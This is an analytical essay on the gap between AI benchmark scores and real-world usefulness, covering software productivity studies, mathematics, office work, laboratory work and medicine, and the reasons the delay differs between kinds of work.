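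If the change among the ten returning developers is real, AI went from slowing them down to speeding them up in less than a year. But both of the later intervals include no effect, and METR does not trust the estimates. In a survey, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Others worked on something else while their agents ran and found it hard to record how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some people, since taking part meant giving up AI for half of their work.

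METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than its figures, but it's hard to know by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, puts the overall speed-up in the data at 6%. This rises to about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour large effects on the missing tasks and developers. Kokotajlo's lower bound for uplift, which can move a forecast by years, is 1.04. That matches the 4% saving among the new developers, and so comes from data that METR considers unreliable.

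### Evidence of a shorter delay

AI's early success on MirrorCode, Adamczewski's program-rewriting benchmark, shows that large programs are not always a serious obstacle. The goal is always clear, because the new program should behave exactly like the old one.

This supports Lifland and Jurkovic's view that AI will handle more code fairly soon after it can handle long tasks, at least when the goal is exact. It is weaker evidence against FutureSearch's longer estimate, which was about changing a huge existing codebase, because writing a new program doesn't require understanding code that hundreds of other people have written.

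Companies report that AI now writes much or most of their code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Unlike a test score, this figure counts only code that Anthropic decided to use. So whatever kept maintainers from accepting earlier models' first attempts did not stop Anthropic from getting usable code from newer models guided by its own engineers.

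Anthropic reports this figure itself, though, and outsiders cannot check how it counts. The share of code AI writes also differs from the share of work it does. An engineer might spend as long describing a change and correcting the AI's attempts as it would have taken to write the code, and every line would still count as AI-written. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. A few months later, Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed experienced developers down. Their result shows why the time saved has to be measured separately, although they did not study Google's engineers.

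### Why more code has not meant as many more releases

If AI made programmers much more productive, their employers should be finishing more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for this in records of 300 million events, such as code changes, task updates and meetings, at 718 firms. Firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare those that had just started using them with those that had not yet started.

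UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests after adopting AI agents, but saw no statistically significant rise in releases or in the rate at which teams completed planned tasks and features. The extra code was held up in review. The time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, and the share that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled. The maintainers in METR's study had also sent back code that passed its tests.

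Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar pattern. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% in their study but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law shows that this could happen even if the AI's code were perfect. An increase of 180% means 2.8 times as much coding. Suppose that writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release and AI speeds up nothing else:

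1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3

Releases then rise by 30%. If AI wrote all the code instantly, they would rise by only 56%, because people would still have to choose what to build, review it, test it and deal with users. The 36% shouldn't be taken as an estimate, because it is the share that makes the two numbers fit, and 180% is the top of the range. Another possible explanation is that much of the additional code was for changes few people needed. The weak growth in downloads fits that explanation better, although users may take time to find new software.

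A delay in review is partly a capability gap and partly an adoption lag. People would have less to check if AI could write or review code as dependably as a trusted colleague, but in March 2026 most of the review comments in Chen and Stratton's data still came from people. Firms can also reorganise without any improvement in AI, and they had begun to, with 14% more of their employees taking part in reviews. Releases might therefore have kept increasing even if AI research had stopped at that point.

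This makes the amount of code a poor measure for extrapolating uplift. If a firm's coding activity has risen 2.8-fold and its releases 1.3-fold, its uplift is 2.8 or 1.3 depending on which the forecaster measures.

### AI doing AI research

The AI 2027 forecast concerns work at an AI company, which, unlike most open-source projects, involves many experiments with a measurable result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot on this kind of work. METR gave all participants the same task of making a fine-tuning script run faster, and randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

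Because METR chose the task, nobody could hold back work they wanted to do with AI. But a program can score this task at any moment, as in RE-Bench, so the result is weak evidence about work with unclear goals. The pilot also had no group without AI, so the 1.8 measures how much better one model was than another as an assistant. The uplift over working without AI could be much larger or smaller. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, which makes such studies more necessary.

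Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are far higher than anything METR measured. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model believed it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR's investigation of the company had found that the pace of progress had only doubled.

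The two numbers measure different things, so they need not contradict each other. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered without much thought and partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still used AI mainly as an assistant. METR also acknowledges that its own figure, which comes from easily checked tasks, may overstate the real improvement.

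METR's report is more independent than a company announcement, despite Anthropic's redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

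An independent test of whole research projects had a less favourable result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

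Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate. In the AI 2027 forecast, a superhuman coder does the engineering while people choose the research directions, so the rejected papers bear mostly on the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. The engineering the agents completed is some evidence that a superhuman coder will arrive early. But a superhuman coder must do everything an AI company's best engineer does, at 30 times the speed, and two research projects test only a small part of that.

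OpenAI's figures come closer to everyday work, although they are self-reported. In September 2026 the company announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed human intervention. Even if the agents had succeeded at every task of that length, they would have done fewer than half alone. The first milestone on Lifland and Jurkovic's list requires 80% on projects that take about a month.

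How much those interventions reduce the benefit depends on how long they took. A researcher who spends five minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour task still saves most of a day, while one who has to work out a new plan for the agent may save very little.

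## Mathematics, office work, laboratories and medicine

Outside software, few studies have judged the same piece of AI work by both a benchmark's standard and an employer's, so a forecaster has to compare a saturated or nearly saturated benchmark with a separate test that is closer to the job. The two tests usually differ in subject matter as well as realism, which makes the gap between their scores harder to interpret than in software.

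### Mathematics: known answers and open problems

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Its hardest tier, Tier 4, contains research-level problems, but their authors already know the answers and a program can check them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) puts the best score at about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

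Epoch had corrected the benchmark in the meantime, because 42% of all FrontierMath problems contained errors. According to systems-analysis.ru, the corrected version of June 2026 has 43 Tier 4 problems. Two are public and don't count toward the main scores, so 97.6% means solving 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%. The corrections explain little of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original 50 problems impossible, a score of 5% on all 50 would have been only about 9% on the sound ones.

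*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test made up of unsolved mathematics problems. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. From the 652 that were open in August 2026, Bloom chose 68 that he thought especially difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The AI system must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

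Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two of the 68 open problems, or 3%, and that four other leading models solved none. In the same month, Astra scored 98% on research-level problems with known answers.

Epoch made further, less systematic attempts with Astra, which brought the total cost to over $220,000 and the number of solved problems to five. Astra solved the original two problems in all ten of its attempts, never spending more than $271. Its solutions to the other three cost between $363 and $1,384, so none would have counted under the $300 limit. It attempted most of the remaining 63 problems between two and five times without solving any. The 3% score was therefore not due to bad luck, and a moderately larger budget would not have raised it much.

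No person had solved these problems either, so the results don't show that AI is far behind human mathematicians. The test is also harder than a mathematician's job in one respect, because a Lean proof has to derive any known theorem that is missing from Lean's library, whereas a mathematician can cite it. An OpenAI model settled one of Erdős's conjectures, about distances between points, with an 18-page written proof, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

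#### The October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems or groups of related problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 Erdős problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in this release. That is 12 more than Astra solved in Epoch's own attempts. The count includes solutions by anyone, at any cost, so comparing it with the 3% doesn't show how much one model improved on another.

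OpenAI's figures give a better idea of how often its model succeeds. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The 372 are about 9% of that total. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI claims complete solutions for only 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems posed. The real success rate may be somewhat higher, since OpenAI left out lesser results. The solutions were cheap, though, with the average one using about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's expensive subscription. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

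Checking the manuscripts is taking much longer than producing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. Another 14 proofs needed repairs by 10 October, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 of the 719 remaining manuscripts (42%) had Lean proofs of their main results.

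In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quoted Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about the proofs without a Lean version.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet done this for the release. The Lean proof may also follow a different argument from the paper it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations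 of fluid flow. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution.

The state of checking varies widely among the best-known claims:

| Claim | Published | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem | 8 September 2026 | Lean proof runs, but does not match the paper |
| New limits on where the Riemann zeta function can be zero | 6 October | Lean proof of a nine-line statement, which an outsider has rechecked |
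| No algorithm can tell whether any given equation has a solution in fractions | 6 October | Relies on two other new results from the same release, unconfirmed on 10 October |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in physics | 26 October | OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists examine it |

The second row is the strongest evidence, because a nine-line statement leaves little room for mistranslation. But it is also the least typical, because OpenAI did not follow its standard procedure for that result and probably used far more than three hours of computing.

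Mathematicians also have to make their correct proofs understandable and usable to other mathematicians. Infobae reports that one mathematician could not follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, and that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, found that the texts he looked at cited other people's work better than earlier ones had. In August, Cotra had heard similar doubts about AI's ability to explain its results. There is less evidence about whether AI can choose good questions. Several mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model had posed some of the problems itself, because they were so specific, but the company did not answer when *Scientific American* asked.

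The delay in mathematics depends almost entirely on the target. Bloom estimated that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026, a month before Astra saturated Tier 4. The capability gap was therefore zero or slightly negative if the target is to solve an important open problem now and then. AI is still far from solving most of the open problems it is given, as is every human mathematician. It has also not reached the intermediate target of writing mathematics that experts can read and trust without months of work.

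Mathematicians started using AI before benchmark saturation. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that mathematicians acknowledged using it in 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and credited it with a substantial contribution to the research in 6%. Translators had also adopted AI before it could translate as well as they did.

### Office work: set tasks and freelance projects

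Three benchmarks test AI on paid work outside software and science. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared how these benchmarks were made. The table's score for the Remote Labor Index is more recent.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 480, from investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 240, mostly design, video, audio and 3D models |
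| Source | Written by professionals | Written by professionals, then made harder for AI | Real projects from the freelance site Upwork |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Material supplied | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files as well | Only what the task needs |
| Grading | Experts compare AI and human work | An AI model checks a list of required points | People compare AI work with the freelancer's |
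| Best score | 74% (February 2026) | 30% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

To build GDPval, OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy and picked occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quote from a spreadsheet and a set of international standards. Graders preferred the work of GPT-5.2 Pro, the best model in February, to the professional's in 60% of cases and considered the two equally good in another 14%.

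That is better than parity, because a system exactly as good as the professionals, with the same share of ties, would win as often as it lost and score 57%. The highest achievable score is unclear, since some tasks may leave little room to improve on the human version. But an employer who used GPT-5.2 Pro for all of these tasks would still get worse work than a professional's about a quarter of the time, and somebody would have to identify those cases.

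#### What a high GDPval score means

Brand and Burnham object mainly to how the tasks are set up. The model gets one fixed request and every document it needs, apart from what it can find on the web, and returns one set of files. It never has to ask a client what they really want, revise a draft after criticism or remember a company's policies. Real data also tends to be messier than the data in the tasks, because task writers remove personal and confidential details. About 5% of the tasks have become easier since OpenAI wrote them, because they ask for a forecast or an analysis of a period that was then in the future, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

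On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski said that OpenAI had presented GDPval as something like a leading indicator of automation, and that it had not succeeded as one because productivity statistics had not followed the scores. Burnham thought it would have been foolish to expect them to, though he had found AI much better over the past year at writing the kind of report that takes him less than a day. He quoted Brand's comparison of GDPval tasks to fixing single bugs in software. AI that could fix bugs has changed programmers' daily work without replacing them.

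On this reading, GDPval can show when an office worker can hand over a well-described task to AI, and the capability gap for the rest of the job starts at that point.

#### Real projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, at an average of about $600 each. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to the freelancers' standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports higher rates for newer models, with 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.

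Part of the rise from 2.5% came from better testing conditions. The first agents had one hour per project and little suitable software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised each draft. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because it costs more to run.

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents don't isolate the effect of realism on AI's performance. The first two both count how often AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, and the scores were 74% on GDPval and 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index. That gap may partly reflect the kind of work involved. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of multimedia work, because its projects were chosen so that people could judge them by looking or listening, and AI is generally weaker at multimedia than at text. An AI system could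 therefore be excellent at ordinary office work and still score badly. APEX-Agents avoids this problem because its tasks mostly need a written answer. The best model scored only 30% on it, though the tasks take people just two hours. Irrelevant files may be one reason, but its designers also deliberately made the tasks harder for AI, and Brand and Burnham suspect that its awkward set of 79 software tools held the models back.

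The Center for AI Safety also tested whether AI could do the grading. It built an automated judge, adjusted it to agree with people on older models, and then used it on two new ones:

| Model | Human graders | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge put the models in roughly the right order but rated the new ones two to three times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom along with a realistic picture of it made by an image generator. A grader has to open the 3D file to see that the model is crude, and current AI systems are poor at operating that kind of software. A forecaster who relied on the automated judge would have thought GPT-5.5 had already passed the level that Fable 5 later reached with human graders.

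The center also found that AI's success rate did not fall as projects took people longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Forecasts based on time horizons, the length of task that AI can do, are therefore a poor guide to when AI will be able to do this mixture of work, even if they work well for software.

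The scores still allow a rough projection. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, passing through 2.5% and then 15.8% eight months later, reaches 50% around February 2027 and GDPval's 74% around June 2027. That would be 16 months after GPT-5.2 Pro had that score on GDPval. But the curve has the same weakness as the early fits to RE-Bench. It rests on two points and an assumed ceiling, and it assumes that the improvement in testing conditions will continue.

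#### Epoch's own jobs

Epoch also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including graphic design and short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. The models had to find the context they needed and use the same tools as the staff, and graders judged their work as they would a colleague's.

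Epoch concluded that AI could not yet do these jobs. The 65% is an average over scoring lists, so it does not mean that staff could have used 65% of the work as it stood. In February 2026, the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job. AI failed every task, and he expected it to succeed some time before the end of the decade. The 65% score eight months later makes his forecast look cautious, although the two experiments used different tasks and scoring, so they don't give a rate of improvement.

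### Laboratory work

AI has done well on written science questions for some time, but Burnham argues that GPQA only really became saturated in the winter of 2025, two years after its release. AI passed human experts earlier on some tests about practical laboratory problems. In April 2025, Götting and colleagues reported in *Virology Capabilities Test* that OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of questions correctly, while expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

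*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps people do laboratory work. In a summer 2025 trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks. Half, chosen at random, could use AI models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

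These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. A rough 95% interval for AI's effect on the completion rate runs from a loss of about nine percentage points to a gain of about six. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

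The trial took place several months before GPQA was saturated, so it can't be used to measure a delay after saturation. Its models are also well over a year old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. The trial measured how far AI helps beginners, so even a repeat wouldn't show how much time AI saves trained scientists or how well it plans experiments. Experienced scientists may get more out of the same answers than beginners do.

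### Medicine

Medical exams were among the first professional tests on which AI did well. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, which has a pass mark of about 60%. Google's Med-PaLM scored 67.6% in December 2022. Less than a year later, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori et al., 2023) reported 90.2% for GPT-4 with carefully designed prompts.

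In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) at the University of Oxford then tested what happens when ordinary people ask such models for medical advice. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of ten medical situations and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever source they liked. The researchers also gave the situations directly to the models.

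| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with AI did no better than the control group on either question. This is medicine's closest equivalent to METR's comparison in software, because the models and the medical situations were the same in both rows. The only change was that a member of the public had to describe the problem and interpret the reply, which reduced accuracy in naming the condition by more than 60 percentage points.

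Choosing the right action (the second column) matters more to a patient than recognising the condition, and the models were unimpressive at it even when working alone. They almost always recognised a relevant condition but chose the right action only slightly more than half the time. The exam scores were misleading because they left out the conversation with the patient and mostly tested recognising conditions, which was not the main difficulty.

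Bean and colleagues found that neither exam-style questions nor patients simulated by another AI model predicted how badly the real conversations would go. A company that tested its medical chatbot on simulated patients would therefore have overestimated it. The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. It also used written situations, and people may describe their own symptoms differently.

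AI has done better as an assistant to medical staff, though not always. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, barely more than the 74% scored by those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so doctors, like the public, did not get the full benefit of the model's diagnostic ability.

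In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues from OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, report a larger study of 39,849 visits by real patients. Clinicians who had a tool based on GPT-4o that read their notes during a visit and warned them about possible mistakes made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than clinicians without it. OpenAI has an interest in the result, and fewer errors don't prove that patients became healthier. But GPT-4o was also one of the models that gave members of the public no measurable benefit in the Oxford study. A forecast of when AI will "give medical advice" therefore has to specify whether clinicians or the public will be using it.

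### The four fields compared

Each delay in the table runs from the date of the benchmark result to the latest evidence that AI still fell short of the target. If the gap is still open, the delay is a minimum.

| Field | Benchmark result | Result closer to the work | Delay so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4: 97.6%, September 2026 | 2 of 68 open Erdős problems on a fixed budget, September 2026 | None for occasional open problems | Dependable success, and proofs that experts can readily follow |
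| Office work | GDPval: 74%, February 2026 | Remote Labor Index: 15.8%, July 2026; Epoch's own tasks: 65% of the scoring list, October 2026 | At least 8 months | Work that needs context, revision or visual skill |
| Laboratory work | GPQA: saturated in winter 2025 | Novices completing the core tasks: 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without, summer 2025 | Unknown, because the trial came first | A trial with 2026 models, and one with trained scientists |
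| Medicine | MedQA: 90.2%, November 2023 | Public using 2024 models: no better than the control group | At least 6 months | Reliable advice to patients, and proof of better health |

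## Why the delay differs between kinds of work

AI could solve an occasional open problem in mathematics before it saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier, but in translation it didn't match humans until about six years after an early claim that it had. People have suggested six causes for these differences: how easily a program can check the work, how much background knowledge the task description leaves out, how reliable the work has to be, whether it involves physical action, how much it depends on other people, and whether the benchmark contains only tasks that are easy to score. A cause can put AI a fixed number of months behind on some kind of work, or slow its progress on that work so that the delay keeps growing.

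### Fixed and growing delays

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses nine existing benchmarks to estimate time horizons outside METR's own software tasks. METR estimated how long the questions would take a person, then used mostly published scores to work out the task length at which each model would succeed half the time. For benchmarks that published only an overall score, METR assumed that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, as it does on METR's own tasks.

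In early 2025 the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, contest mathematics and programming, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were far shorter but doubled about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months.

If two kinds of work have the same doubling time, the one with the shorter horizon stays a fixed time behind. For a horizon 50 times shorter and a doubling time of four months:

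delay = 4 months × log₂ 50 ≈ 23 months

This agrees with METR's description of computer use as about two years behind. If the doubling times differ, each further doubling adds the difference between them to the delay. The next table supposes that the software horizon is one hour today and doubles every four months:

| Horizon to reach | Software takes | Extra delay if the horizon starts 50 times shorter but doubles as fast | Extra delay if it also starts at one hour but doubles every 20 months |
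|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 months | 23 months | 16 months |
| 8 hours | 12 months | 23 months | 48 months |
| 64 hours | 24 months | 23 months | 96 months |

For any task much longer than two or three hours, the work in the third column would not be the last at which AI matches humans, although a forecast based only on today's horizons would put it last.

METR's estimates are rough. For one mathematics benchmark, a METR researcher timed himself on 28 questions, and for programming problems he used times he remembered from preparing for job interviews. The estimates for computer use rest on very few benchmarks. METR also says it does not know how large the gap between benchmarks and real tasks is, or whether the gap is a constant factor or a difference in the rate of progress. So the comparison shows that both kinds of delay are possible, but not which kind follows the saturation of a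 benchmark.

#### When length says little about difficulty

METR left out benchmarks on which longer tasks are only slightly harder for AI. On questions about videos, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82% for clips under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 minutes to an hour. METR dropped any benchmark where, for most models, doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

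By that rule, much office work would have no meaningful time horizon either. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models on more than 6,000 written tasks drawn from a US government list of occupational tasks. People with experience of the work judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. The acceptance rate was only about 7 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long, so each doubling of length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.08. The curve for all 41 models together crosses 50% at about 100 hours, although many of those models were small or old. METR has not measured a horizon close to that long for the best models on software.

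Some of this flatness may come from the method, since workers estimated the task times themselves and rough estimates make the effect of length look smaller than it is. But a forecast for office work probably needs a success rate for particular tasks instead of a time horizon. Mertens and colleagues found that leading models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. They estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

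### Cheap automatic checking

If a program can score an attempt in seconds, an AI company can train a model by having it make thousands of attempts and reinforcing the ones that pass. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work partly for this reason. Fast automatic scoring also helps after training, because a user can keep running the model until an answer passes.

The clearest support comes from MirrorCode, the program-rewriting benchmark. On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski explained that the AI gets a working copy of the original program, which it can run but not read. It can compare its output with the original's any number of times, so it can measure how much work is left. AI rewrote a program of about 16,000 lines, a task he guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks. When he spoke, it had not yet finished the hardest programs, which have around 100,000 lines.

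Whether a program can check the work only partly explains the delay. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems but hardly any open Erdős problems, even though a program can check the FrontierMath answers and Lean can check the Erdős proofs. A check can show that an attempt failed without showing what to try next. In office work, no program can grade GDPval's reports and spreadsheets, yet the best model matched or beat the professionals on most of them.

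Software is easy to check, which helps explain why AI reached a given pass rate on tests about a year before maintainers would accept its work at the same rate. Easy checking might also make the delay grow if companies train mainly for what tests can measure, though METR's reviews gave only weak evidence that the delay is growing.

### Benchmarks made of tasks that are easy to score

A benchmark's designers can also lengthen the delay, even if no one trains AI on the benchmark. They tend to leave out the parts of a job that are expensive to score, so AI can saturate the benchmark while making little progress on those parts.

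The translation experiments are the best evidence for this. When professionals judged meaning, they preferred the human translation only if they saw whole articles, partly because a benchmark of isolated sentences doesn't test whether names stay consistent.

Mertens and colleagues' results by occupation show how misleading such a selection can be. AI's success rate was highest, at 69%, for installation, maintenance and repair, and lowest, at just under 50%, for legal work. This doesn't mean that AI is closer to replacing electricians than lawyers, because the study covered only tasks that a language model could help with, which excludes most of an electrician's work.

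Work is often hard to score only because scoring it is expensive. On the podcast, Burnham cited the International Mathematical Olympiad, where two judges mark each proof against detailed guidelines, which they revise as unexpected answers come in. Adamczewski noted that human marking used to be too expensive for benchmarks with a thousand or more questions but becomes practical for those with only a few long tasks. Human marking is not enough, though, if the tasks are too neat. People graded both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, yet GDPval was much closer to saturation.

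This cause may also hide the longest delays. METR suspects that people build benchmarks for abilities they expect AI to gain within months. If so, comparisons between benchmarks mostly leave out the work on which AI is improving slowly.

### Background knowledge that the task leaves out

People doing real jobs rely on earlier conversations, unwritten rules and familiarity with past work, whereas most benchmark tasks include all the information needed to complete them. A model can therefore do well on a benchmark and still be no more useful to an employer than a capable person who is new to the job.

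METR's comparison of maintainers and contractors fits this account, since AI performed much like the contractors, who didn't know the code. The delay would stay constant if newcomers were at the same disadvantage on tasks of every length, but would shrink if Lifland is right that familiarity matters less on long projects.

MirrorCode suggests that the delay depends on whether the AI can find missing information. The original program's documentation is sometimes unclear, but the AI can run the program to settle a question. Similarly, the models that scored 65% on Epoch's own staff work had to find the context they needed in the organisation's files. This evidence covers only recorded knowledge. If only one employee knows why a client gets special terms, the AI has to realise that it should ask.

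An employer can shorten this delay without better AI by writing more down, so the delay is partly an adoption lag. Firms with good records could get useful work from a model earlier than their competitors.

### The reliability the job demands

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how much longer people must wait for AI if they need it to succeed 99% of the time instead of half the time. Suppose that for every minute of work, measured by how long a person would need, an AI agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

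success rate on a task of length t = (1/2)^(t / 50% horizon)

The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same formula:

horizon at p = 50% horizon × ln p / ln 0.5

For 99%, this gives 0.01005 / 0.693, or about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. Closing that distance takes log₂ 69 ≈ 6.1 doublings. The last column uses the seven-month doubling time that METR (2026) reports for its full series since 2019:

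| Success rate needed | Share of the 50% horizon | Doublings to catch up | Delay at 4 months each | Delay at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3.1 | 1.6 | 7 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 1/6.6 | 2.7 | 11 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 6.1 | 24 months | 43 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 9.4 | 38 months | 66 months |

On this model, if horizons keep doubling every four months, someone who needs a 99% success rate on day-long tasks will wait about two years after AI reaches 50%. The delay stays the same as long as the horizons at different success rates grow at the same pace. Ord reports that they did in METR's first study, where the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days.

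#### The measured ratios don't fit

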